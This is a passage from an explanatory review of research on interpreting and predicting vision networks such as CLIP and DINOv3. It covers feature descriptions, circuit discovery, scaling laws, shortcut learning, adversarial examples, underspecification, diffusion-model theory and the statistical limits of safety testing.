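A company could in principle use such tricks to mislead an auditor, but nobody hid a circuit like this in the networks that researchers normally study. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a check for those networks. Two photographs of cats activate many of the same neurons in a network, so a good visualisation of a cat neuron should activate them too. In ordinary networks, visualisations mostly took different paths from photographs. They also proved that a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network. These results weaken any claim that rests on visualisations alone. They do little to weaken the evidence for curve detectors in InceptionV1, because Cammarata and colleagues also tested those with hand-sorted photographs, drawn curves and a handmade copy.

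### Features as changes to the mix of natural images

If the strongest photographs show only the extremes and synthetic images leave the range of natural pictures, a better description might cover everything in between. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to describe a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x among natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p). The solution is

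q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x))/Z

where β grows with the chosen activation and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 for 90% of natural images, 2 for 8% and 4 for the remaining 2%. With β = 1, the three groups make up 35%, 23% and 42% of q. With β = 1.1, they make up 28%, 22% and 50%, so a small change in β has a small effect. The usual method, collecting pictures above a threshold, is more sensitive to small changes. At a threshold of 1.9, four in five of the selected pictures have an activation of 2, and at 2.1 none do. If the pictures with an activation of 2 show wings and those with an activation of 4 show feathers, the feature's apparent meaning depends on the researcher's choice of threshold.

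Zhou and colleagues draw pictures from q with an image generator, which they nudge towards higher activation at each denoising step. They tested this on 100 features of a convolutional DINOv3 model, obtained with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for this method, 1.92 for an improved form of feature visualisation and 1.95 for a method that steers the generator with text. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for this method than for the other two.

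The rating study did not include photographs, which were the better explanation in the earlier human experiments. The pictures depend on the generator as well as on DINOv3, and the paper acknowledges that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. More importantly, "faithful" in this proposal means that the pictures activate the feature, so the method would give an excellent description of neuron c in the stripe network, although the network never uses that neuron.

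### Sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Comparisons with untrained networks have also raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. The main evidence comes from language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

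The researchers scored the features with a common method, in which one language model reads text that activates a feature and writes an explanation. A language model then reads passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those words activate the feature. In many cases the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time. The scores then dropped almost to chance, so the test can detect some kinds of nonsense.

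A random network can score well because its input already has structure. Each word enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, and random weights turn it into another list that is still specific to that word. An autoencoder can then find a feature that responds only to "serendipitous", and the explanation "the word serendipitous" will be correct even though it doesn't describe anything the network learned. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. The usual scores don't capture this difference.

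Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned computation. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The researchers also cite a study of chess networks in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

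Images already have structure, such as edges and patches of colour, so an autoencoder could plausibly find readable features even in an image network with random weights. A study that reports readable features in DINOv3 would be more convincing if it included the same measurements on a DINOv3 with random weights. Removing a feature is a more direct test of whether it matters to a decision. Ding and colleagues' noise experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 were a version of this test.

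### A tenth of the connections

A circuit is a stronger claim than a heat map or feature description, because it specifies which parts of the network are supposed to produce the output. Żukowska and colleagues can therefore test their circuits by intervention. They compare photographs with copies from which software has removed the object, and look for each class's circuit using 128 photographs that the network already classifies correctly. On the label-trained ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class.

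The experiment shows that a tenth of the connections can carry the information that distinguishes a picture with a zebra from the same scene without one. It does not show that the network could recognise zebras with the other 90% removed, because those connections were still carrying the signal from the edited copy, which includes the whole background.

The researchers designed the comparison this way to keep background patterns out of the circuits. But the method can also overlook the shortcuts that a safety check should find. If a network identifies fish by the angler's fingers, and the software removes only the fish, the fingers appear in both versions of the picture. The connections that respond to the fingers then carry the same signal in both, so the search discards them.

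The circuits for written labels passed a harder test. When Żukowska and colleagues damped the signal along these circuits in a CLIP model, misleading text in large letters fooled the model in 2.8% of cases instead of 39.1%. Accuracy on pictures with such text rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about one point. For text around the border of the picture, accuracy on clean pictures fell more, by about seven points. Damping the same number of random connections was much less effective.

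Damping random connections had a larger effect in another experiment, in which CLIP had to match pictures to captions, some with words for weapons inserted. Damping a weapon circuit reduced the rate of wrong matches from 11.7% to about 5%. Damping random connections as a control reduced it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

The circuits are only moderately stable. The researchers repeated the search 20 times per class with different photographs and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. They attribute the variation to redundancy, as with neurons a and b in the stripe network, and suggest treating a circuit as one of several plausible ones. Some of the variation also seems to come from using too few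 photographs, because the overlap grew steadily as they increased the number from 8 to 128.

### Certified circuits and the mistakes they leave out

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn stability into a guarantee. They take 50 pictures of a class and delete each one with a probability of 60%, then run an ordinary circuit search on what remains. After 1,000 such runs, they keep a component if it appeared in significantly more than 95% of the circuits. They reject it if it was missing equally often, and leave it out as undecided otherwise. If p is the probability of deletion and τ the required share of runs, the kept components stay the same after any

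r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ)/log p⌋

changes to the set of pictures, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17 and r is 1. Adding, removing or replacing one picture therefore can't change the verdict on any component that the method has decided, with a confidence of 99.9%. With 1,000 pictures per class, the method can guarantee stability against 59 changes and still find good circuits.

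In the main experiments, the components were the 3,840 channels at the outputs of four blocks of ResNet-101, a convolutional network. To test a circuit, the researchers set all other channels to zero and measured accuracy on pictures of the circuit's class. The figures in brackets are the shares of channels kept.

| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
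| ImageNet, the same pictures used to find the circuits | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Blurred ImageNet pictures | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Photographs selected to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

Anani and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that certified circuits capture the concept better, but it is a problem for the circuits as explanations of the network, which gets most of the difficult pictures wrong. A faithful explanation would reproduce the network's mistakes, yet the circuit and the network must disagree on at least 87% of the photographs selected to fool classifiers.

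The accuracy test is also lenient, because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100% on crocodiles. Testing it on other animals would expose this, and comparing its answers with the network's on each picture would measure faithfulness more directly. Certification also helped much less on a vision transformer, where the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

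The guarantee is that the search would find the same circuit if the pictures were slightly different. A search that made the same mistake every time would also meet this standard, so the guarantee doesn't show that the circuit matches what the network computes. For digital watches, the ordinary search included neurons that respond to hands and wrists. The certified circuit leaves many of them out because the search did not select them consistently when the pictures changed. The researchers call such neurons spurious, and the circuit is more accurate without them. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, removing these neurons makes the circuit a worse explanation of the network.

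## Whether the training data and procedure predict behaviour on new images

Someone who knows a network's training data and procedure might be able to predict what the network will do without explaining any neuron or circuit. Lillicrap and Kording would welcome this, since they want people to study how networks learn instead of trained weights. But predicting an average is much easier than predicting a single output. Two networks that each name 80% of photographs correctly have the same average, yet they may misname the same photographs or entirely different ones. If their mistakes never overlap, they disagree about 40% of the photographs.

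### Error rates and power laws

In many experiments, a network's error rate E follows a power law,

E = βCᵅ

where C is the amount of data or computation and α is a negative number. With α = −0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.79. An error rate of 30% falls to about 24%, and another tenfold increase brings it to 19%. Halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times as much data.

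Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, fitted this formula to CLIP models that they had trained on up to two billion public image-text pairs. In their fit, C is the amount of computation, which grows with the size of the network and the number of pictures it processes. For ImageNet they found α = −0.11. Their best network had an error rate of 22%, so if the curve continues to hold, ten times the computation should reduce it to about 17%. They also used the curve to forecast that a large network, which they only had the resources to train for a shorter time, would reach 79.1% accuracy with longer training.

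Researchers have to measure the exponent in experiments because they can't calculate it from a description of the data, and it changes with the data. OpenAI's original CLIP models have the same architectures and were trained in nearly the same way, but on a different, private dataset. Their α was −0.16, so halving the error takes about 76 times the computation, compared with 545 times for the models trained on public data. In a test of matching pictures to captions, however, the models trained on public data improved faster. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the datasets cause these differences.

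Their curve also describes only the best network at each level of computation. Two smaller networks gained nothing or got worse when the dataset grew from 400 million to two billion pairs, unless they also trained for much longer.

### How often a thing appears on the web

An average over all of ImageNet hides large differences between categories, and those differences are partly predictable. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging network found it there. They also measured how well ten CLIP models and 24 image generators handled each concept.

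For CLIP, accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time a concept became ten times as frequent:

accuracy = a + b·log₁₀(frequency)

If b were 10 points (a made-up value), going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird would improve accuracy as much as going from 100,000 to a million. This relationship implies lower accuracy on rare concepts, and more than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in all of the datasets.

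Frequent concepts are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the trend. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a set of 200 million and retrained on the rest. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures with a different mix of concepts.

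As a further test, the researchers collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small snakes however many pictures a network has seen. The gap was smaller for larger models, which scored about 1.6 points higher on the rare concepts for each extra point on ImageNet.

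A later paper, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), tested CLIP on new combinations of familiar objects, using pictures whose objects had never all appeared together in a training picture. CLIP had ten guesses to find the picture that matched a caption. It did about as well as on known combinations, and the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted its success. For two objects with frequencies of 100 and 10,000, that mean is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, so a rare object lowers the predicted success for the whole combination.

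*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. Qu and Xie measured how often two words share a caption compared with what chance would predict. If one word appears in 10,000 of a million captions and another in 1,000, they would share about 10 captions by chance. If they actually share 1,000, the pair is a hundred times as common as expected, and if they share only one, it is a tenth as common. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs that ranked highest on this measure than for the 5% that ranked lowest. Using a much larger CLIP model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

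Qu and Xie also found the effect in real photographs, which suggests that it isn't only a result of the generator drawing odd combinations badly. They pasted a small picture of another object into ImageNet photographs, and accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the two objects were an unusual combination. Training CLIP further on such edited photographs nearly removed the gap for new photographs edited in the same way, but made little difference on the generated pictures.

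The two teams gave CLIP different tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues used captions that name the objects and allowed ten guesses, so a network can do well by recognising each object separately. Qu and Xie asked for a single label out of 1,000 when the picture also contained a distracting object. Wiedemer and colleagues' definition of a new combination is also loose, because a picture with four objects counts as new even if every pair of them appeared together in training.

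Outsiders can't count how often a concept appears in the training data of the newest commercial models, because they don't have the data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses word counts from Google Books as a substitute. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL recognised emotions with common names better than those with rare names. This fits the earlier findings, but books are a poor substitute for web captions, and emotions with rare names may be subtler and so harder to recognise.

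### Sketches, paintings and other styles

CLIP became famous partly because it coped with distribution shift, a difference between the pictures a network trained on and those it meets in use. Typical ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the reason. They compared networks by effective robustness,

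ρ = A₂ − b(A₁)

where A₁ is a network's accuracy on the ordinary test, A₂ its accuracy on the shifted test, and b(A₁) the shifted accuracy that ImageNet classifiers with the same A₁ usually reach. If a classifier that scores 75% usually drops to 63%, a CLIP model that drops from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of robustness: the amount of training data, its diversity, the captions used in training, the text used in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained some networks on the pictures with this text and others on the same pictures with labels. The networks trained with text were no more robust than those trained with labels. The researchers concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause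 and that the other four contributed little.

Diverse training data could help in two ways, however. A network that has seen many styles may learn what a dog looks like in any style, or the training set may simply include the styles later used for testing. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 7.9% of a web dataset of 200 million pictures were sketches, paintings and similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained a CLIP model on 57 million web pictures that were nearly all natural photographs. This model did much worse on renditions than CLIP's reputation would suggest, and they concluded that CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles is largely an illusion.

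Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the two effects by controlling which styles CLIP saw in training. They tested it on sketches of categories that most of the training sets contained only in other styles:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
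| The same, plus sketches of other categories that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helps, so CLIP's robustness comes only partly from having the test style in its training data. But training on sketches of the tested categories helps more. For crude doodles, even a wide mix of other styles didn't help.

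The 28.1% is the strangest result because adding sketches to the training set made CLIP slightly worse at classifying sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned to associate the sketch style with the categories it had seen sketched, and so chose those categories for every sketch. In support of this explanation, the result improved to 36.9% when the training sketches showed categories that CLIP couldn't choose in the test. A developer who knew only that the training set included sketches would have wrongly predicted that CLIP would get better at classifying them.

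### What gradient descent learns first

Gradient descent learns some patterns much faster than others. Suppose a network predicts u·s + v·d, and the correct value of both weights is 1. The input s is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and d is independently −0.1 or 0.1 with equal probability. With half the mean squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves u half of the remaining distance to 1, but moves v 0.5% of its remaining distance. If both weights start at zero, after ten steps u has covered 99.9% of the distance and v about 5%.

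In images, s is usually the broad, smooth variation and d the fine detail. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that both classifiers and image generators learn smooth functions before jagged ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. In this limited sense, gradient descent is biased towards simple solutions. This helps predict what a network will learn, but a pattern that is simple for gradient descent may not be the one a person would choose.

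Shortcut learning shows the difference. In the earlier toy example, a fish and an angler's fingers always appeared together, and a network that started with both weights at zero relied on each equally. If the fingers' signal is twice as strong (x₂ = 2 instead of 1), each step changes their weight twice as much as the fish's weight, and training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The network still gives the correct output of 1 for a fish with fingers, but it gives only 0.2 for a fish alone and 0.8 for fingers alone.

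In one real case, a network trained to detect skin cancer relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots before photographing them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that this shortcut improved accuracy on the training data, since the ink recorded a doctor's judgement that might not be visible in the picture. Any network trained to be as accurate as possible on those photographs should use the ink, so someone who had noticed it could have predicted the problem. In the fish example, noticing the fingers would not be enough, because a network could ignore them and still score perfectly.

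Predictions about shortcuts can also be wrong for a whole class of networks. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of an aeroplane with the surface pattern of a clock. People mostly named the shape, while ImageNet-trained networks mostly named the texture, so many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks were biased towards texture.

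Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that texture covered the background of the combined pictures, which strengthened that cue, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead removed one cue at a time. The convolutional network ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter, and 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of small parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

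The filter is weaker than "without texture" suggests, since a nearly identical setting left about half of the texture in place by the researchers' own measures, so the experiment doesn't show that texture is unimportant. It does show that much depends on the training recipe, because a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

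### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture with small changes chosen to make a network fail. The usual method resembles feature visualisation, but it moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss:

x ← x + ε·sign(∂L/∂x)

Here ε is small enough that a person barely notices the change. Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. For example, a network's score might be a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number changes by 0.01 in the worst direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.04.

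This arithmetic explains how such pictures are possible, but not why training produces weights that allow them. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the networks respond to real regularities in the data that people can't see. They altered each picture so that a network misclassified it as another category, labelled it as that category, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that is also useful for recognising real pictures.

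Linsley and colleagues' comparison of networks with primate vision provides some indirect support. Training on adversarial examples discourages a network from using fragile patterns, and a network trained this way came closest to people in which parts of a picture it relied on. When they trained networks to rely on the same parts as people, the networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes also became more like people's.

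If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial examples are a predictable result of training for accuracy alone, because the loss rewards using any regularity that improves accuracy, whether or not a person can see it. That would also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another trained on similar data. But this explanation predicts only a general weakness. To find the particular changes that make a network misclassify a panda, an attacker still needs that network or a similar one.

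The weakness persists in newer models that combine vision and language. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, made adversarial changes to pictures given to LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both models answered questions about the pictures less accurately. LLaVA did better on the unaltered pictures but lost more accuracy under attack, so an ordinary test score would have been a poor guide to robustness. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests a defence for the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP that reduces the number of colour levels in a picture and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. The defence needs no retraining, which is useful when an encoder is already built into a larger system.

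### Fifty networks from one recipe

D'Amour and colleagues tested how much of a network's behaviour its training data and procedure leave undetermined. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, to ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the copies on damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the copies, in percentage points.

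| Test pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, the standard deviation is 2.4 points, so most copies of ResNet-50 score between about 15% and 24%. Choosing the copy that scores best on ordinary pictures wouldn't help much, because that score had no clear correlation with the scores on damaged pictures. The researchers call such a training recipe underspecified, meaning it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

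The difference between predicting average accuracy and predicting single answers is clearest on ObjectNet. After testing 50 copies of ResNet-50, one could predict that the next would score about 26%. But two copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24% of the ImageNet pictures from the same categories. BiT, a larger network trained on more data, was more consistent, but two copies still disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ImageNet pictures.

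The BiT figures probably understate the problem because all 30 copies share the same first stage of training and differ only in how the researchers adapted them.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical networks. They adapted a network to detect eye disease, repeating the process ten times with different seeds. The copies' scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the usual test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed noticeably for the new one. For a network that classified skin conditions, accuracy also varied more between copies for one of the darker skin types, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory. A hospital that relies on a good average score could therefore get a better or worse copy by chance.

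### Calculating a generator's pictures in advance

The best case for predicting single outputs comes from image generators. The theory starts with a puzzle, because a generator that did its training task perfectly would be useless. Its task is to recover the original from a noisy picture y. For a finite training set, the best possible guess is a weighted average of the training pictures xᵢ, with weights

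Wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖y − √ᾱ·xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

where ᾱ again sets how much of the original survives. Training pictures that are closer to the noisy one get more weight.

Suppose the training set has two pictures of a single pixel, black (−1) and white (1), and the noisy pixel is 0.2. At ᾱ = 0.5, the ideal generator gives white 64% of the weight. At ᾱ = 0.9, where there is less noise, it gives white 98%. As the noise decreases, the generator moves the pixel towards white, which increases white's weight and moves the pixel further. The pixel always ends at one of the two training pictures. An ideal generator trained on photographs can likewise only copy them, so real generators make new pictures because they fall short of the ideal.

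Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain this failure with two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that at each step a pixel's new value depends only on a window around it. Equivariance means that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, because it applies the same weights everywhere. They calculated the best possible denoiser with these two limits. It uses the same weighted average, but for each pixel it compares the surrounding window with small patches from anywhere in any training image.

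Different parts of a new picture can then follow different training pictures, producing a mosaic of patches. If the training set contains only an all-black and an all-white picture, the ideal generator can produce only those two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the local generator can produce any of a great many black-and-white patterns, provided each pixel has the majority colour of its own window. The theory needs a correction near the edges, because a network can use the blank border to determine roughly where it is in the picture.

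The researchers compared this calculation with trained networks, starting both from the same random noise. The pictures were small and showed handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The calculated picture typically accounted for about 90 to 96% of the variation in the network's picture, depending on the dataset and architecture. The calculation also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, each pixel depends on a window less than about 5 pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

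This result is remarkable because it predicts individual pictures from the training data without explaining any neuron. But Kamb and Ganguli also had to measure on trained networks how the window shrinks as the noise decreases, so the training data and procedure weren't enough for the prediction. For one architecture trained on faces, they got a better fit from a version without equivariance, where a patch can come only from the same position in a training picture. Their explanation is sensible, since that network can use the whole picture and eyes and mouths usually appear in the same places, though they chose this version after comparing both with the network.

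### Why generators learn before they copy

Locality can't be the whole explanation, because a network that can memorise its training pictures often doesn't. Bonnaire and colleagues trained generators with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. The generators drew good new faces after about 100,000 steps, however many training pictures they had. They began to copy training pictures after roughly 300 steps per picture in the training set, so copying started at about 300,000 steps with 1,024 pictures and about 2.5 million with 8,192. With either set, an engineer who stops training after 100,000 steps but before copying starts gets good new faces and no copies.

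A larger training set delayed copying even when the network processed the whole set at every step, so the delay doesn't arise merely because the network sees each picture less often. The researchers explain it by the order in which gradient descent learns. The ideal denoiser has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular pictures in the training set. The network learns the smooth part first, like the weight u in the toy example, and takes longer to learn the jagged part when there are more training pictures. The researchers derived the same pattern mathematically for a simplified network. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent the jagged part and never starts to copy.

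This theory predicts when copying becomes common, but not which pictures a generator will copy. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two generators trained on web-scale data, reproduced some of their training pictures. Because the theory is about the average training picture, it is of little help to a photographer who wants to know whether a generator will reproduce a particular photograph.

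Neither theory yet covers the generators that most people use, which rely on attention. Attention lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly, which breaks the assumption of locality. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their calculation on a small generator with attention, it accounted for about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for the ideal generator that only copies. The network often seemed to turn the calculated mosaic into a coherent object, but Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative theory of how it does this. Both theories also leave out the written instructions and the training on human preferences that shape the output of generators such as Qwen-Image-2.0.

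The calculation doesn't apply to CLIP or DINOv3 either. It works because denoising a finite set of pictures has a known best solution, which the researchers could write down and then restrict. CLIP and DINOv3 learn to represent each image as a list of numbers that no one specified in advance, and DINOv3's target changes during training.

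## How far opacity limits a safety assessment

People assessing the safety of a network such as CLIP or DINOv3 can't calculate its outputs in advance, so they must test it, look inside it or both. How much its opacity hinders them depends on what they want to establish. A hospital may only want to know how often the network misreads pictures like those in the hospital's archive. It may want to rule out a particular fault, such as judging a mole by the ruler next to it. Or it may want to be sure that the network won't do anything dangerous, whatever picture it receives.

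| Safety claim | Evidence that could support it | Understanding it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate on familiar kinds of picture | A large random test | Enough to predict average behaviour |
| The network does not have one particular fault | Tests aimed at that fault, and a search for the parts that would cause it | What those parts respond to and how the network uses them |
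| The network has no dangerous behaviour at all | A proof, or a complete and correct account of the network | How all the parts together produce the output for any input |

Opacity does not prevent an assessment from establishing a network's failure rate, but it makes it much harder to show that the network has no dangerous behaviour. It also makes danger hard to prove. Amodei writes that because people cannot see inside AI models, they lack definitive evidence that the largest risks are real, so an unexplained network is not necessarily dangerous. In some fields, opacity rules out using a network regardless of the risk. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law can require lenders to explain their decisions.

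### What 10,000 clean results allow

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures, drawn independently from the kind it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians find the highest plausible failure rate by asking when that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

A network with a failure rate above about 0.03% would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests on 10,000 independently drawn images. A tester who sees no failures in such a test can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%, without knowing anything about the network's neurons or weights.

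A failure rate of at most 0.03% means no more than about 11 failures a year for a clinic that examines 100 pictures a day, but up to 300,000 failures a day for a service that processes a billion. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the service would need to test about three billion pictures without a failure. Someone also has to know the right answer for every test picture, and checking three billion of them at one per second would take 95 years.

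The pictures must also be independent. If they are 10,000 frames from 100 videos, and the frames within each video are nearly identical, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent pictures would. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

Even with independent pictures, the limit applies to the average and can hide a high failure rate in a small group:

| Share of pictures in the group | Expected number among 10,000 | Highest plausible failure rate in the group after a clean test |
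|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Usually no limit, because 90% of tests contain no such picture |

These groups matter when the mix of pictures changes. Suppose night scenes make up 1% of the test but 30% of the billion pictures a day the network sees in use. The test can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3% on night scenes, which would mean nine million failures a day. A tester who expects this change can collect 10,000 night scenes and, if the network fails on none of them, lower that limit to 0.03%. But the test results can't be used to calculate a limit for a kind of picture that was missing from the test. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a network with the same test score can behave differently on such pictures.

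Random tests are also a poor guide to how a network handles pictures chosen to make it fail, such as adversarial examples. Because anyone can publish pictures on the web, someone could also tamper with part of a training set collected there to plant a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. If those circumstances arise by chance in one picture in a billion, a test of 10,000 random pictures has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a picture.

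Tests can cover any group or fault that testers have thought of. Looking inside a network could be most useful for finding the ones they have missed.

### Noodles, palm trees and oxen

Reviewers of critical software can follow every path through the code, or even prove mathematically that it does what it should. OpenAI compared neural networks with such software when it introduced activation atlases, which its researchers developed with colleagues at Google. An activation atlas is a map of the patterns that many neurons form together. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of such patterns from a network and made a feature visualisation of each region of the map.

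One atlas showed how an image classifier tells a frying pan from a wok. Unsurprisingly, the network treated woks as rounder and deeper, but it also treated noodles as evidence for a wok. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan, the network changed its answer to "wok" 45% of the time. They designed other attacks around features the network used for two different categories, and some worked up to 93% of the time.

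The atlas was useful because it gave the researchers the idea of combining noodles with a frying pan, which a random test would seldom do. Checking whether the noodles fool the network doesn't require an atlas. The atlas was less useful for predicting the network's answer to a single picture, because the noodles did not change the label in more than half of the pictures.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated much of this search. For each neuron, their program collects about 30 pictures that activate it strongly and crops them to the part that matters. A version of CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron. CLIP does the same for written descriptions, so the program can compare the two:

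alignment = s(neuron, description) − s(neuron, empty text)

where s is the cosine between two lists. If a neuron's similarity is 0.31 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to an empty text (made-up values), its alignment is 0.09, and the program counts it as a palm-tree neuron. A result of zero or less means that the description doesn't fit.

A person audits a category by writing down what the network should use and ignore. For "ox", the researchers listed curved horns and a wide muzzle as valid, and palm trees and watermarks as spurious. The program then sorts the neurons into valid, spurious and unexplained, and estimates how much each one contributes to the answer.

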